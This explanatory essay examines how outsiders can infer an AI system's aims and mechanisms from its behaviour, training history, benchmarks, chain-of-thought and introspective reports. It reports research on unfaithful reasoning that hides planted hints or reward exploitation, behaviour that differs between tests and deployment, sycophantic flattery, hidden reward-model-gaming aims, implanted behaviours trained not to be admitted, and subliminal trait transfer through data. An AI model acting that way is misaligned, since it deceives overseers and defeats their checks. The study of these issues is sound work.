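This solution requires an agent that makes no mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know how rational the agent is. They model the agent as a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's skills and biases. The observer sees the agent's policy π and looks for a pair with *p*(*R*) = π.

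Take a chess player who usually wins but often overlooks attacks by knights. All the pairs in this table produce exactly the same moves in every position:

| Planner | Reward | The player, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Looks a few moves ahead but overlooks some knight moves | Winning | Wants to win and has a weakness |
| Makes the player's actual moves, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Has habits but wants nothing |
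| Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the player actually makes, 0 for others | Wants to make exactly these moves and never errs |
| Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the player actually makes, 0 for others | Always does what it wants least |
| Reverses the reward, then plans as in the top row | Losing | Wants to lose but is so bad at it that it usually wins |

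Watching more games can't reveal whether the player wants to win. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who knows the whole policy and can therefore predict every move.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The three pairs in the middle of the table are close to this minimum because each is the policy plus a few lines of code. The losing player's program is about as long as the top row's because they differ only by two minus signs.

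The top row also needs details that the policy leaves out, such as which moves are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the pair most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. The conjecture may be wrong for some systems. If a chess program consists of a search for winning moves, the shortest description of its moves might well be that search and the aim of winning. Even then, the sensible pair would only be about as simple as its rivals. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, which nobody has defined exactly, because a contrived one could make any pair the shortest.

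The choice of pair matters to anyone who wants to help the player, because someone who trusts the bottom row would help it lose. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if we assume nothing about the planner, then whatever a helper does, some reward consistent with the player's behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Adding assumptions or data

The most common remedy is to assume that agents are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes but choose better options more often. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If one move is worth 2 and the only alternative is worth 1, the player picks the better one 73% of the time. This assumption rules out the explanation that the player wants to lose, because someone who makes mostly winning moves must value winning. But it also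 treats errors as random, so if the player overlooks the same knight attack every time, an observer using this method would conclude that the player likes losing pieces to knights.

Owain Evans and colleagues dealt with some systematic errors by specifying them in advance. Their method infers preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. It can't be expected to handle a bias that nobody included.

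Other researchers try to learn the planner from data. One way is to start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit the agent's behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try. Another is to use cases where the reward is known. For instance, if the chess player enters a tournament with a large prize, we can be fairly sure they want to win, so their mistakes there show how they plan. We can then use what we learned about their planning to interpret games where their aim is less clear, as long as they plan the same way in both.

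People judge one another's aims and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what people want and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have learned from observing behaviour alone. Those assumptions may suit a human chess player better than an AI system. An AI system's developers, though, chose the reward used to train it. The system may not pursue that reward, but knowing it gives an observer evidence about the system's aims that its behaviour can't provide.

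## What a system's history and uses reveal

An AI system's history includes more than the reward used in training. Even when the weights are secret, outsiders often know roughly how the developer trained the system, what kind of data went into it and what people now use it for. Some of this information is enough to predict the system's mistakes before anyone tests it.

### Predicting errors from the training task

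Biologists predict what animals can do from the problems the animals have to solve. Clark's nutcracker is a bird that hides thousands of seeds each year and digs them up months later, so it ought to have a good memory for places. In tests of that memory, it does better than the scrub jay, a related bird that relies much less on stored seeds.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to language models in *Embers of Autoregression*. Developers train these models mainly to predict the next word of internet text, a task called autoregression. McCoy and colleagues argue that some versions of a task should therefore be harder for the models than others, even when the same simple rule solves every version.

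McCoy and colleagues' main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Moving every letter back by the same number of places decodes any message, whatever the shift. The researchers still expected language models to do better with common shifts and likely messages.

The reason for the first prediction is practice. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it appears about 60 times as often in internet text as a shift of 2. The second prediction comes from Bayes' rule:

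P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the cipher text, and the second measures how likely the message is in general. With perfect decoding, only one candidate fits, so the second factor makes no difference. But a neural network rarely rules out any candidate. Suppose the cipher text stands for "The cat sat on the map", and the model's imperfect decoding favours "map" over "mat" by 20 to 1. If "mat" is 100 times as likely as "map" at the end of that sentence, the two factors together favour "mat" by 5 to 1, so the model wrongly answers "mat".

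Both predictions held for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It also did much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 2. In one message it changed the name "Annathon" to the more familiar "Annabeth". The pattern also appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it gave the wrong answer when asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31.

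McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for language models, not that the models can't handle them. In Marr's terms, their argument is about what the system computes and leaves the algorithm open, so it doesn't imply that a model works out the two factors and multiplies them. The errors don't identify the training task either, since a person reading a smudged letter also tends to guess the likelier word.

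Later models have a more complicated training history. OpenAI trained o1, from 2024, to write a long chain of thought before answering, using rewards for solving reasoning problems. It probably also trained o1 on next-word prediction, so we'd expect o1 to do better than earlier models but still do somewhat worse on uncommon text and tasks. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found this in a preview version. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare versions of a task mostly disappeared, but it came back on harder problems, such as putting words that all began with *i* into reverse alphabetical order.

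OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length, which sometimes differed between tasks even when accuracy was about the same. The model was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of a list of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer task.

Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, report a further improvement with o3-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model. At its highest effort setting, it decoded 98.4% of seven-letter words, averaged over all 25 shifts, so it can't have been much more accurate on common shifts than on rare ones. GPT-4o, which lacks this reasoning training, decoded 79.5%. But Chen and colleagues used only likely words, so their test doesn't show whether unlikely ones still cause errors. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found that they did for GPT-4o.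 With a shift of 3, it correctly encoded or decoded 82% of texts made of English words but only 16% of texts made of nonsense words.

Errors can also have causes unrelated to what the theory predicts. When Chen and colleagues prompted o3-mini to choose a strategy first, its score fell from 98% to 25%, largely because it put its answers in the wrong format.

### Tracing answers to training data

Knowing the training objective helps an observer predict broad patterns, but the observer may also want to know where a particular answer came from. A few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can search it. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of tokens of training text for exact matches with the output of the institute's OLMo models. A match doesn't prove that the model copied the text, and the search misses paraphrases and translations.

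When the training data is secret, an observer can test whether the model can recite a text. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 popular riddles and a version of each altered to remove the trick. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay for three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine recent models, all with extended reasoning switched off, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. People did better on the altered versions, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals.

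The researchers then gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle (odds ratio 1.43, where 1 means no effect) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). Memory explains this pattern better than difficulty does, because if the memorised riddles had been easier, we would expect their altered versions to be easier too.

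Searching for text and testing recitation can't measure how much a training example affected an answer. The direct way to measure this is to remove the example, train the system again and compare, but that is far too expensive for a large model. An *influence function* estimates the effect without retraining:

influence of *z* on *q* = −∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example and *q* is a question paired with an answer. The loss *L* measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇*L* lists how the loss changes as each weight changes. *H* describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. The formula computes how the weights would move if *z* counted slightly more in training, and then how that movement would change the loss on *q*. A negative influence means *z* makes the answer in *q* more likely.

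For example, suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, which it outputs for every input. If we train it on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 and use half the squared error as the loss, *w* settles at their average, 3. To find how the 6 influences the model's error on a new number, 4, we first calculate the slope of the loss on each number, which is 3 − 6 = −3 for the 6 and 3 − 4 = −1 for the 4. *H* is 1, so the influence is −(−1)(1)(−3) = −3, which means giving the 6 more weight in training would reduce the error on the 4. The same calculation predicts that adding a second 6 would move *w* from 3 to 4. Retraining on 1, 2, 6 and 6 gives 3.75, which is close to the estimate.

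Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using further approximations. In a 2025 study, Laura Ruis and colleagues used it to rank five million training documents by their influence on two language models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. For mathematical questions, the influential documents hardly ever contained the answer. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to others, and many of these documents set out a method in words or code.

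Xinyi Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 without reading any weights. They compared the probabilities that models gave to their outputs with how often related phrases occurred together in the training data. The two matched most closely for factual questions, while translation and mathematics depended less on such repetition. Even for factual questions, though, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google found that the documents that most influenced a model's answer were often not the ones that stated the fact, although the two sets overlapped more in larger models trained on more text.

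These results make it unlikely that the models find slopes by recalling memorised answers, but they don't show what the models do instead. A page of code for calculating slopes could lead a network to learn either the general formula or a set of shortcuts that work for small numbers. Influence functions also require the weights, so an outsider who has only the training data can't calculate them. The data can still be very useful to an investigator, and it was decisive in one 2025 audit.

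### Data that looks meaningless

Even an observer who reads all the training data may not be able to tell what a model will learn from it. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they call subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than number sequences, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time, and the student more than 60%.

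The researchers got similar results with other animals, and with computer code in place of numbers. They found no signs of the traits in the data, either by reading it themselves or by giving it to language models. Putting the numbers in the student's prompt instead of training on them had no such effect.

The transfer usually failed when the teacher and student came from different original models. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical explanation for a simplified case. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher did, one small step of training to imitate the teacher on any input can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, and generally moves them closer. The student therefore picks up some of the teacher's other behaviour along with the numbers. A student that starts from different weights won't necessarily change in the same way.

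The effect of a dataset depends on the network that learns from it, so an observer can't determine that effect by reading the data alone. Other parts of the system's history may help. For example, if an observer knew that a model had been trained on numbers generated by a copy of the same model with a preference for owls, they would have a good reason to ask the trained model about owls.

### Earlier versions of the system

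Developers usually save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing them shows the order in which the network's abilities appeared. Suppose an early checkpoint of a network trained to add gets every sum in its training data right but most others wrong, while a later one gets new sums right too. The observer can infer that training first produced something like a lookup table and then something more general. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this sequence in 2022 in small networks trained on arithmetic-like tasks. Some started to get unseen cases right only long after memorising the training examples, a pattern the researchers called grokking.

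Checkpoints provide external evidence when the observer only tests their answers to questions. Reading their weights or activations requires internal access, and the two methods can give different dates for the same change. Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside the checkpoints of a network learning to add on a clock face and found that the angle-based procedure had been forming gradually well before the network's accuracy on new sums jumped. An observer who tested only the answers would have thought the procedure appeared at the same time as the jump.

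In 2023 the research group EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints from the training of each of its Pythia language models, so anyone can study how those models changed during training. Companies that sell access to their models rarely publish checkpoints. Their customers can compare successive releases, but these may differ in size, data and training method at once.

### Growing a system and understanding it

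An observer with a complete history would have all the training data in the order it was used, the training program, and the random numbers it used. On suitable hardware, they could rerun the training and get the same weights, but they would still have to explain how those weights produce the system's capabilities.

Researchers who retrain a system from an incomplete history might not get the same mechanism. A different design can lead a network to learn the pizza procedure instead of the clock procedure, and a different random seed can change which attention heads perform the task.

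Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, distinguishes growing a mind from understanding it. He supports the distinction by separating the nearer sources of a mind's abilities from the more distant ones. Human understanding comes from brains, and brains come from evolution, the more distant source. Someone could therefore understand natural selection and still not know how a mathematician finds a proof. Similarly, a developer may understand every line of a training program and still not know how the network it produces arrives at its answers.

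A system's history still has some use as evidence. Biologists could predict from the way a nutcracker lives that it has a good memory, but they would have to study its brain to find out how it stores the locations of its hidden seeds.

### What records of use show

Users make requests that testers didn't think to include, and they make far more of them, so records of use contain rare events that tests miss. If a system fails badly in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including a failure. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 failures daily.

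Users may also notice behaviour that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after good results in its standard tests and in a trial with some users. Within days people were posting examples of the model flattering them and praising bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update. It later said that its pre-release tests had not included a specific test for this behaviour.

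Records of use are harder to interpret than test results. They show what people asked but often not whether the answer was right. People also tend to stop using a system for tasks it does badly, and they may never use it for tasks where they have a better tool. If few people ask a chatbot to add long numbers, the reason may be that it adds badly or that they use calculators instead. Outsiders also depend on the provider for the records, and usually get only summaries. One such summary, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists, found that practical guidance, finding information and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use, which is better evidence about the users than about how the model works.

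A system's current behavior can also be a poor guide to what it could do. According to tsvibt, the elements of a mind tend to be more general than their current uses, so an observer who tracks only those uses will be surprised when the mind applies an element to something new. Several elements may also deal with the same thing without the mind connecting them. His example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Mathematicians worked with various precursors before unifying them, and the resulting theory had consequences that would have been hard to foresee from any of the precursors.

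Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found a case in 2022 that fits this argument. An OpenAI language model solved 17.7% of a set of arithmetic word problems when they asked only for the answer, and 78.7% when they added "Let's think step by step". They hadn't changed the weights, so the model already had what it needed to solve most of the problems, but anyone judging by its earlier answers would have thought it could solve few of them. Observers therefore have reason not to treat a system's present uses as the limit of its abilities, though they can't tell from this argument which abilities it has in reserve, or how many.

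### One model, two scores

The software around a model can make as much difference as the wording of a question. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the aim. People can solve all the games, and an AI system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

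The scores come from two different harnesses, the programs that show the model the game and pass back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness works in the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The two headline scores also used different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare them one setting at a time:

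| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Comparing scores across the two harnesses can also make progress between models look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness.

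OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol two months before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

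The higher scores suggest that these models could discover many of the rules but lost track of what they had worked out. An observer who saw only the low scores might conclude that the models were bad at discovering rules. Comparing the scores therefore helps explain the failure without access to the weights. But the better harnesses changed two things at once, so the scores don't show how much each one contributed.

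ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard score compares models under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the tools its provider built for it. Neither score measures a model's ability independently of conditions, since that ability depends partly on the harness.

### From tests to ordinary use

Astra's testers knew which two conditions they were comparing. Drawing conclusions about untested conditions is harder, especially if the system can tell a test from ordinary use. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks whether tests can verify a system's alignment (roughly, whether it follows the aims and rules its developers intended).

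His theorem assumes that testers see only a finite range of behaviour, that the system's behaviour can depend on cues that are more common in tests than elsewhere, and that two possible accounts of the system predict the same behaviour in the tests but different behaviour outside them. Under these assumptions, the tests can't show which account is true.

The last assumption comes close to stating the conclusion, so the proof is short. The theorem's more useful implication is that more data from the same tests won't help decide between the two accounts, because it fits both equally well. The theorem doesn't assume that the system is trying to mislead anyone. A system may behave differently in tests because its training data contained many questions in the same format, and Santos-Grueiro points out that the tests can't distinguish this from a difference that serves some aim.

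More encouragingly, he also proves that a system can respond to the difference between tests and use only as far as its inputs indicate which is which. If the inputs gave no indication, the overall distribution of its responses would be the same in both. Testers can therefore reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary use, for example by taking questions from deployment records. They could still miss rare failures, just as trying combinations at random can miss the one that opens a lock.

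The theorem applies to an observer who knows only how the system behaves under test. The system's history may give the observer a reason to prefer one of the two accounts. For instance, if the training data contained thousands of examples in the test's format and few that looked like ordinary requests, the observer should be more cautious about assuming that a good test result will carry over to ordinary use.

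## What a system's own explanations reveal

An outsider can also ask a language model how it got an answer. The model will usually give a clear and plausible explanation, but that explanation is evidence about the mechanism that produced the answer only if it depends on that mechanism.

A model's answer may depend on its chain of thought, because the model writes the chain of thought first. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can hold intermediate results. An observer who can edit the text can check whether the answer depends on it. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this by cutting models' reasoning short and inserting mistakes. The effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task.

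An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have helped produce the answer, so it is evidence of how the model got there only if the same process also shaped the explanation. Reports about internal states must meet a similar condition. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires them to be accurate and to change when the state changes. A model trained to call itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned. Lindsey also requires the state to influence the report internally, rather than through the model's earlier output. A model that keeps mentioning bread and then reports a preoccupation with bread may have inferred this from its own text, which an outsider can read too.

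### How a model added 36 and 59

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic described what happened inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it added 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, a method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, which maps the steps a model takes on a single prompt. The graph had two main paths running side by side:

- *The size of the sum.* Some parts of the network respond to numbers of roughly the right size. They activate a part for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates another for "the sum is near 92".
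- *The last digit.* Other parts respond to numbers that end in exactly 6 or 9. They activate a part for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activates another for "the sum ends in 5". This works like a stored table of one-digit sums.

The estimate of 92 is slightly off, but 95 is the closest number to it that ends in 5, so the two paths together give the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. They also traced the sum within that conversation and found the same parts at work as before, with no sign of carrying in the graph. However, their method relies on an approximation of the model and can miss other paths.

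The part for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also has uses that nobody would guess from the model's explanation. For example, it is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998, which ends in 8 as expected, since 9 + 9 = 18. This supports the claim that the part supplies the last digit.

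The model learned to add and to explain addition from different kinds of text. Training on sums adjusted the weights towards whatever computation predicted the totals. The model learned to explain addition by predicting explanations written by people, who were mostly describing what they had learned at school. Training to predict text doesn't require the model's explanation to match its own computation.

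The model's explanation describes a correct way to add, but not the one this model uses. An outsider could still treat it as a hypothesis and look for errors that support or contradict it. A dropped carry would give 85, for instance, while an estimate that was too high could give 105. But the explanation gives the outsider no reason to think of the two-path procedure.

### Confabulation in people

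People also give sincere explanations of their choices that leave out the real cause. Psychologists call this confabulation. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it.

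Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about what causes such behaviour, rather than by observing their own minds. In several studies, people's accounts of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of others who had only heard the situation described. In such cases, an observer learns little by asking. The model's explanation that it carried the 1 in its sum is similar, since most people would have guessed the same.

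### Planted hints

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to see, so researchers commonly test faithfulness by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. Suppose a model picks B on a multiple-choice question. The experimenter asks again but adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

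Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and code that appeared to show how a grader would mark the question. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily more faithful. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

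Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and the same kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Young also reports that three scoring methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

In a keyword search, Young found references to the hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who sees only the final answer would miss most of them. However, a model may mention a hint without relying on it, so a keyword match doesn't prove an acknowledgement.

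*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different arguments for each. For example, it might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue the reverse when the names in the question are swapped. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

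The Anthropic researchers who studied the sum also traced how a hint can shape the model's reasoning. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which leads to 4, and the graph showed that it had reached 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's reasoning led to that one instead. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever they suggested.

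An outsider could also have varied the suggested answer and found that the reasoning depended on it. But the researchers needed internal access to see that the model had divided 4 by 5.

### When a task needs written reasoning

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against assuming that a chain of thought explains a model's decision, and reports that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI treated it as a way to make models interpretable. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, replies that the hint tests were too easy to support a general distrust of reasoning text. It points out that a model can use a simple hint without mentioning it, but if the hint takes several steps to decode, the model has to write them down, where a reader can see them.

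To test this, METR gave three models maths problems that they had failed every time, along with clues to the answers. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One is an email exchange about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. The emails explain that the answer is the original length plus 4, or 15. In 21,272 runs with clues that a model couldn't decode without writing, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

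METR counted a chain of thought as faithful if it either mentioned the clue the model had been given or showed the model working through it. In one of METR's invented examples, a model claims to have seen some numbers in a dream, then uses them to work through the clue's arithmetic. Under a stricter standard that required mentioning the clue, the models often failed, even with difficult clues. Their chains of thought therefore revealed more about the steps they took than about where those steps came from.

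METR also gave the reasoning to OpenAI's o3 without showing it the clues. o3 detected the use of a clue 99.3% of the time and wrongly reported one in 3.8% of runs without a clue. But the models never solved the problems in the clue runs unaided and sometimes solved those in the other runs, so o3 may have relied partly on how hard the problem looked. METR had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

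Arav Dhoot found a similar difference between easy and hard hints in 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without saying so, but rarely did this when the hint required calculation.

Another reply is that a chain of thought may leave things out without being wrong about what it includes. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) sampled many answers to each question from three small models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its answers would have about the same chance. For hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, more attempts barely raised the chance of a mention. The paper's stronger evidence is that some of a hint's effect on the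 answer passed through the reasoning even when the text didn't mention the hint. In those cases the text helped produce the answer, but a reader couldn't have learned about the hint from it.

How much an observer can detect by reading a model's reasoning also varies between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that observers can detect less this way in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol.

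### Describing learned behaviour

Models can sometimes describe tendencies that nobody trained them to describe. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without any description of it. A model trained to choose risky gambles then described itself as inclined to take risks, and another trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure.

These reports describe behaviour, so the researchers could check them against the models' choices and the training data without reading any weights. A report of a preference for risk doesn't explain how the model compares two gambles.

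Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked inside models with this ability. They reproduced nearly all the effect of the fine-tuning by adding a single fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations. The same change may make a model both choose risky gambles and describe itself as risk-seeking. If so, the model could describe itself accurately without examining its own choices. They also found that the ability was specific to each kind of task, so an accurate report about gambling is no reason to trust the same model's report about the code it writes.

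A model may have some information about itself that outsiders lack. In a study by Felix Binder and colleagues, models predicted their own behaviour more accurately than other models did after training on records of it. This advantage was in predicting what the model would do, so it doesn't show that a model can explain how it does it.

### Detecting an injected concept

To check a report about an internal state, an experimenter needs to know what the state is, so Lindsey created the state himself. He recorded a model's activations while it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations for a comparison text. The difference is a steering vector that represents capital letters. He added this vector to the model's activations in a new conversation, told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts", and asked whether it detected one.

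Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its reply, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The commercial models Lindsey tested reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

Lindsey asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. To answer yes, the model has to respond to the presence of the injection. If he had asked what it was thinking about, a model pushed towards the word "love" could have answered "love" without registering anything unusual. Lindsey treats a yes as indirect evidence that the model represents facts about its own state. He also warns that other details in the replies, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense", may be invented.

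*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models with published weights. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Of 4,733 wrong guesses by Qwen3-235B, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was.

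Some of the detections may occur because injections make Qwen more likely to agree. At one setting, injections led Qwen to report feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. It reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same setting, so this tendency probably doesn't explain all the detections.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces how detection works in another open model, Gemma 3 27B. By default, some parts of its later layers push it towards answering no. An injection activates parts of earlier layers that suppress those later parts, which makes a yes more likely. Largely separate parts of later layers name the concept. The version of the model trained only to predict text reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another model with published checkpoints, the ability to tell the difference appeared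 after training on pairs of answers with one marked as better.

When Macar and colleagues removed an internal signal that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. A model may therefore carry the information internally even when it reports detecting nothing.

The models in these experiments report a state, not a mechanism. Gemma's answer that it detects a thought doesn't describe the parts of the model that produce the answer. The experimenters needed internal access even to check whether the report was true, because they had to insert the concept into the model. An outsider who gets the same report in an ordinary conversation can't check it.

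### Training models to report what they learned

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to report their own behaviour more reliably. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, choosing a behaviour for each, such as mentioning tidal pools in every context, so they knew which descriptions would be correct. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. They could then attach the adapter to a new copy and ask it the same questions.

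Researchers tested an adapter meant to make models describe their own learned behaviour. They used AuditBench, an existing set of 56 models that each have an implanted behaviour and extra training not to admit it. With the adapter, 50 of the models correctly described their behaviour at least some of the time, and auditors can use such descriptions as leads to investigate. The adapter also worked on models trained to answer harmful requests in a secret code. In seven of nine cases, a summary of the models' reports correctly identified that they had learned not to refuse harmful requests, but the reports didn't mention the code.

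False reports are a serious problem. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to models with no special behaviour, these models tended to report behaviours from the adapter's training examples. A report from a new model could therefore describe a real behaviour or just repeat one from those examples. To decide which, an auditor can test the model for the behaviour. This test requires only external access, but attaching the adapter requires the model's weights.

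The reports also gave little idea of why a model behaved as it did. One test model had a hidden aim of scoring well with reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. It had learned 52 habits that served this aim, such as adding chocolate to recipes. With the adapter, it described 16 of the habits but never mentioned the aim.

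## Understanding human-like minds and very different minds

People can often work out what someone believes or feels from very little evidence, without asking. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two travellers who get stuck in the same traffic jam and reach the airport half an hour after their planes were due to leave. One learns that his plane left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When asked which man was more upset, 96% of people chose the second, though they knew nothing else about either traveller. An observer can rarely be so confident about an AI system after one short description.

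### Theory and simulation

Philosophers have two main accounts of how people do this. According to the *theory* account, we know many rules about minds, most of which we have never put into words. One might be that a near miss upsets people more than a wide one. We apply these rules to the traveller much as an engineer applies rules about loads to a bridge.

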